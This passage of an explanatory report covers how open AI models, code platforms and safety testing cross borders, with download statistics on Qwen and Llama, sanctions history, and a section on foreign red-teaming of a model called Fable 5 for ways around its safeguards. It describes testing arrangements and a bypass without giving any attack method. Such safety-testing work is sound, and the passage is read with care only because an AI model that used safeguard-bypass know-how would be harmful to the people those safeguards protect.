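| Lambert and Brand | Leading language models, November 2023 to March 2026 | 56% | 35% |
| *Economies of Open Intelligence* | Popular new models, 2025 | 44.2% | 27.9% |
| Stanford | All models, August 2024 to August 2025 | 17.1% | 15.8% |

The Stanford shares are low partly because around half of all downloads on the platform are of models from individuals and groups with no clear home country. Many of these uploaders adapt or compress large companies' models, so a model downloaded from them may still be based on a Chinese one.

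Derivatives are a better guide to what researchers build on. A derivative is a model made by training, compressing or otherwise altering an existing one. Lambert and Brand calculate that 70% of new derivatives in February 2026 were based on Chinese models, almost all from Alibaba's Qwen family. The Next Web's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model, by a smaller margin* reports that Hugging Face counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives in August. Alibaba claimed more than 300,000.

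Alibaba claims 3 billion downloads in six months, more than the 2,045 million Hugging Face reports for Qwen for the year so far. Even the lower figure is about three times the total for Google and Meta together. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) puts Google at 418 million and Meta at 227 million.

None of these figures measures the number of researchers. Automated tests download the same small model repeatedly, while a company may download a large one once and serve it to a million customers. Models with fewer than ten billion parameters account for about three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked. In February 2026, six small Qwen models had as many downloads as everything from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral and three Chinese developers combined. Small models matter a lot to universities because a student can often train one on a single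 graphics card.

### If Qwen stopped appearing

Thorbecke warns in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that an end to Chinese open releases could be devastating for start-ups and research institutions abroad. If Alibaba stopped publishing Qwen, researchers would lose new versions of a model family that comes in many sizes. A student can try an idea on the smallest model and then check whether it works on a larger one with a similar design. Researchers would also lose a common starting point. When two teams train the same base model in different ways, they can attribute the difference in results to their methods, which is harder if each team starts from a different model.

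The decline of Meta's Llama models is the closest thing to a test. In August 2024, 44% of new derivative models were built on Llama. Meta then released few new open models, and by February 2026 that share had fallen to 11%. On OpenRouter, which routes users' requests to many models, Llama's share of open-model traffic fell from 37.4% to zero in a year, though that count includes only the ten most used models each month. Research on open models did not shrink. Total downloads in Lambert and Brand's sample grew sixfold in the year to March 2026, and developers mostly turned to Qwen.

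They could do so because Qwen was at least as good. If Chinese developers stopped publishing, the main substitutes would be American. Lambert and Brand find that OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super have been 17 to 20 times as popular as their benchmark for models of that size, and that the best Chinese open models lead the best American ones by less than the download figures suggest. Most researchers could therefore probably switch without losing much, but they would then have fewer suppliers, nearly all under American jurisdiction.

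China's draft export controls would not cause this as written, because they propose automatic licences for open releases. Most of the models people download are also hundreds of times smaller than the draft's size threshold, though the draft could cover a few of them on other grounds. Cloud services are a more immediate concern. Shivam cites Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, who expects Chinese companies to offer their best open models through foreign cloud providers late or not at all because of compliance work. This would affect universities without large computers of their own sooner than companies with data centres.

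#### Why old weights lose value

A downloaded model gives the same results for as long as someone has the software and chips to run it, which is an advantage for some research. A scientist can repeat an experiment on the same weights five years later, whereas a hosted model's provider may have changed or retired it by then.

The model still loses value in other ways. It contains nothing about events after its training, and its developer may no longer fix its flaws. Newer models also overtake it, so findings about it gradually become less relevant to the systems people use. According to Hugging Face, interest in an open model usually peaks almost immediately after release, and engagement lasts about six weeks on average.

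The six-week figure measures attention, and a model can stay useful for much longer. Llama still accounted for 11% of new derivatives long after most users had moved on. If all Chinese releases ended tomorrow, a historian who had trained a Qwen model to read old handwriting would lose almost nothing for years, but a team studying how AI agents make mistakes would soon be studying mistakes that newer agents no longer make.

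### Code and data on shared platforms

In 2025 Hugging Face had 13 million users, more than two million public models and over 500,000 public datasets. Stanford HAI counts 5.6 million AI projects on GitHub, Microsoft's code-sharing site. Both platforms belong to American companies and must follow US sanctions law.

Few research groups could replace what these platforms provide. Ai2 (2026), an American non-profit that publishes its models with their training data, announced in August that Hugging Face was roughly tripling Ai2's storage to nearly two petabytes, or two million gigabytes. Hugging Face also lifted its usual limits on download speed. A university in Jakarta hosting a comparable collection would have to pay for the disks and for every foreign download.

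Sanctions have limited developers' access to software tools before. In 2019 GitHub restricted accounts in Iran, Syria and Crimea to comply with US sanctions, and some developers lost the use of their private projects. GitHub restored full service in Iran in January 2021, after the Treasury gave it a licence.

When China blocked Hugging Face, its researchers had domestic sites to turn to, so the main drawback was duplicated work. A smaller country might not have the money or the users to support such sites.

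The most popular models would be fairly easy to save. The top 200 make up about 0.01% of the models on Hugging Face but nearly half of all downloads, so another site could meet much of the current demand by copying a few hundred models. The rest would be harder to replace because they include specialised work, such as speech models for languages with few speakers, that perhaps only one laboratory has uploaded.

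Robotics could suffer most, because researchers have to record robots in the physical world to get their data. The number of robotics datasets on Hugging Face grew from 1,145 in 2024 to 26,991 in 2025. If half of the contributors could no longer use the site, each side would have to repeat many of the other's recordings. This has not happened yet, although Hugging Face notes that people already tend to use models and datasets from their own region, even when others are available.

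### Safety testing across borders

Before Anthropic released Fable 5, Britain's AI Security Institute helped look for ways around the model's safeguards. Anthropic says the institute, the US government, private organisations and its own staff spent thousands of hours on this in total.

A second team testing for attacks is useful even if the first is very good. Suppose a kind of attack succeeds once in 1,000 attempts. A team that makes 1,000 attempts has a 37% chance of never seeing it work. If another team makes 1,000 independent attempts, the chance that both miss it is 14%. The second team helps more when it thinks of different attacks than when it uses the same list as the first.

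Foreign testers need access to the model some weeks before release and the company's permission to attack it without being blocked. They also need a version with the model's filters switched off, to learn what would happen if the filters failed. In return, the foreign government has to provide secure computers and vetted staff, and keep its findings secret until the company has fixed any problems they reveal. The company's home government has to allow all of this.

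The June directive contained no known exception for safety testers. Under its terms, British officials would have needed a licence to use Fable 5 again, even to study the bypass that led to the directive. The White House's later request to keep new models from British testers, which it withdrew in October, had a similar effect. The observed harm in both cases is that qualified people lost access. It is unknown whether they would have found anything important in that time.

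Testers repeating someone else's work need the same model version, prompts, settings and scoring method. With a hosted model, they depend on the provider to keep that version available and to tell them when the filters change. Tests are much easier to repeat with open weights. British and American officials could test Kimi K3 without Moonshot's help because anyone could download it. If Chinese developers closed their best models, foreign governments would find it harder to judge how dangerous those models were.

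Sharing information about incidents takes less trust than testing, because one government can warn another that an attack works and describe its signs without handing over a model. Governments need a contact available at all hours, an agreed way to describe how serious an incident is, and legal permission to pass on the details. Broad export rules could get in the way. A company's lawyers might tell staff not to send a working bypass to a foreign colleague until they had checked whether it was controlled technology. Governments could prevent this with a clear exemption. Even rivals may manage this kind of exchange. The United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents in September.

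Safety researchers also learn from published work, and much of it now comes from China. China Internet Watch's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S* (2026) reports that Stanford counted 812 papers on responsible AI from China in 2025 and 394 from the United States. "Responsible AI" covers subjects such as fairness and privacy as well as dangerous capabilities, so these figures don't show which country does more to prevent disasters. They do suggest that American researchers who stopped reading Chinese work would miss a lot of research.

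### The case for restricting exchange

Some results are dangerous to share with anyone. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues reported that drug-design software they had altered to favour poisonous molecules proposed 40,000 of them in less than six hours, including the nerve agent VX. They published a warning but withheld details that would have helped someone repeat the work. Developers who release a model's weights can't withhold them later.

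AI researchers already accept limits on releasing models. Under the NeurIPS code of ethics, authors should release models with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards, such as requiring users to agree to a code of conduct. Authors should also provide enough information for others to reproduce their results, which can conflict with those safeguards. These limits depend on how dangerous the work is, regardless of the author's nationality.

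The argument for restricting particular foreign researchers depends mostly on knowledge that papers leave out. A visiting researcher from a university with military ties could pick up this knowledge only inside the laboratory. The same knowledge is much of what makes collaboration valuable, so a government can't easily remove the risk and keep the benefit. It can limit the damage by controlling only specific unpublished projects with specific partners.

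The American exemption for published and fundamental research serves this aim, but people often act as though the rules were broader than they are. NeurIPS banned institutions that the law allowed it to include, and the professor who avoids Chinese colleagues does public research that the exemption covers. A government that wanted to protect only a few sensitive projects would have to say so clearly enough for universities and conference organisers to believe it.

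A foreign mathematician at an American university can usually publish and discuss her work freely. If she moves to a company that trains frontier models and keeps its research private, her access to her own project may depend on a licence.
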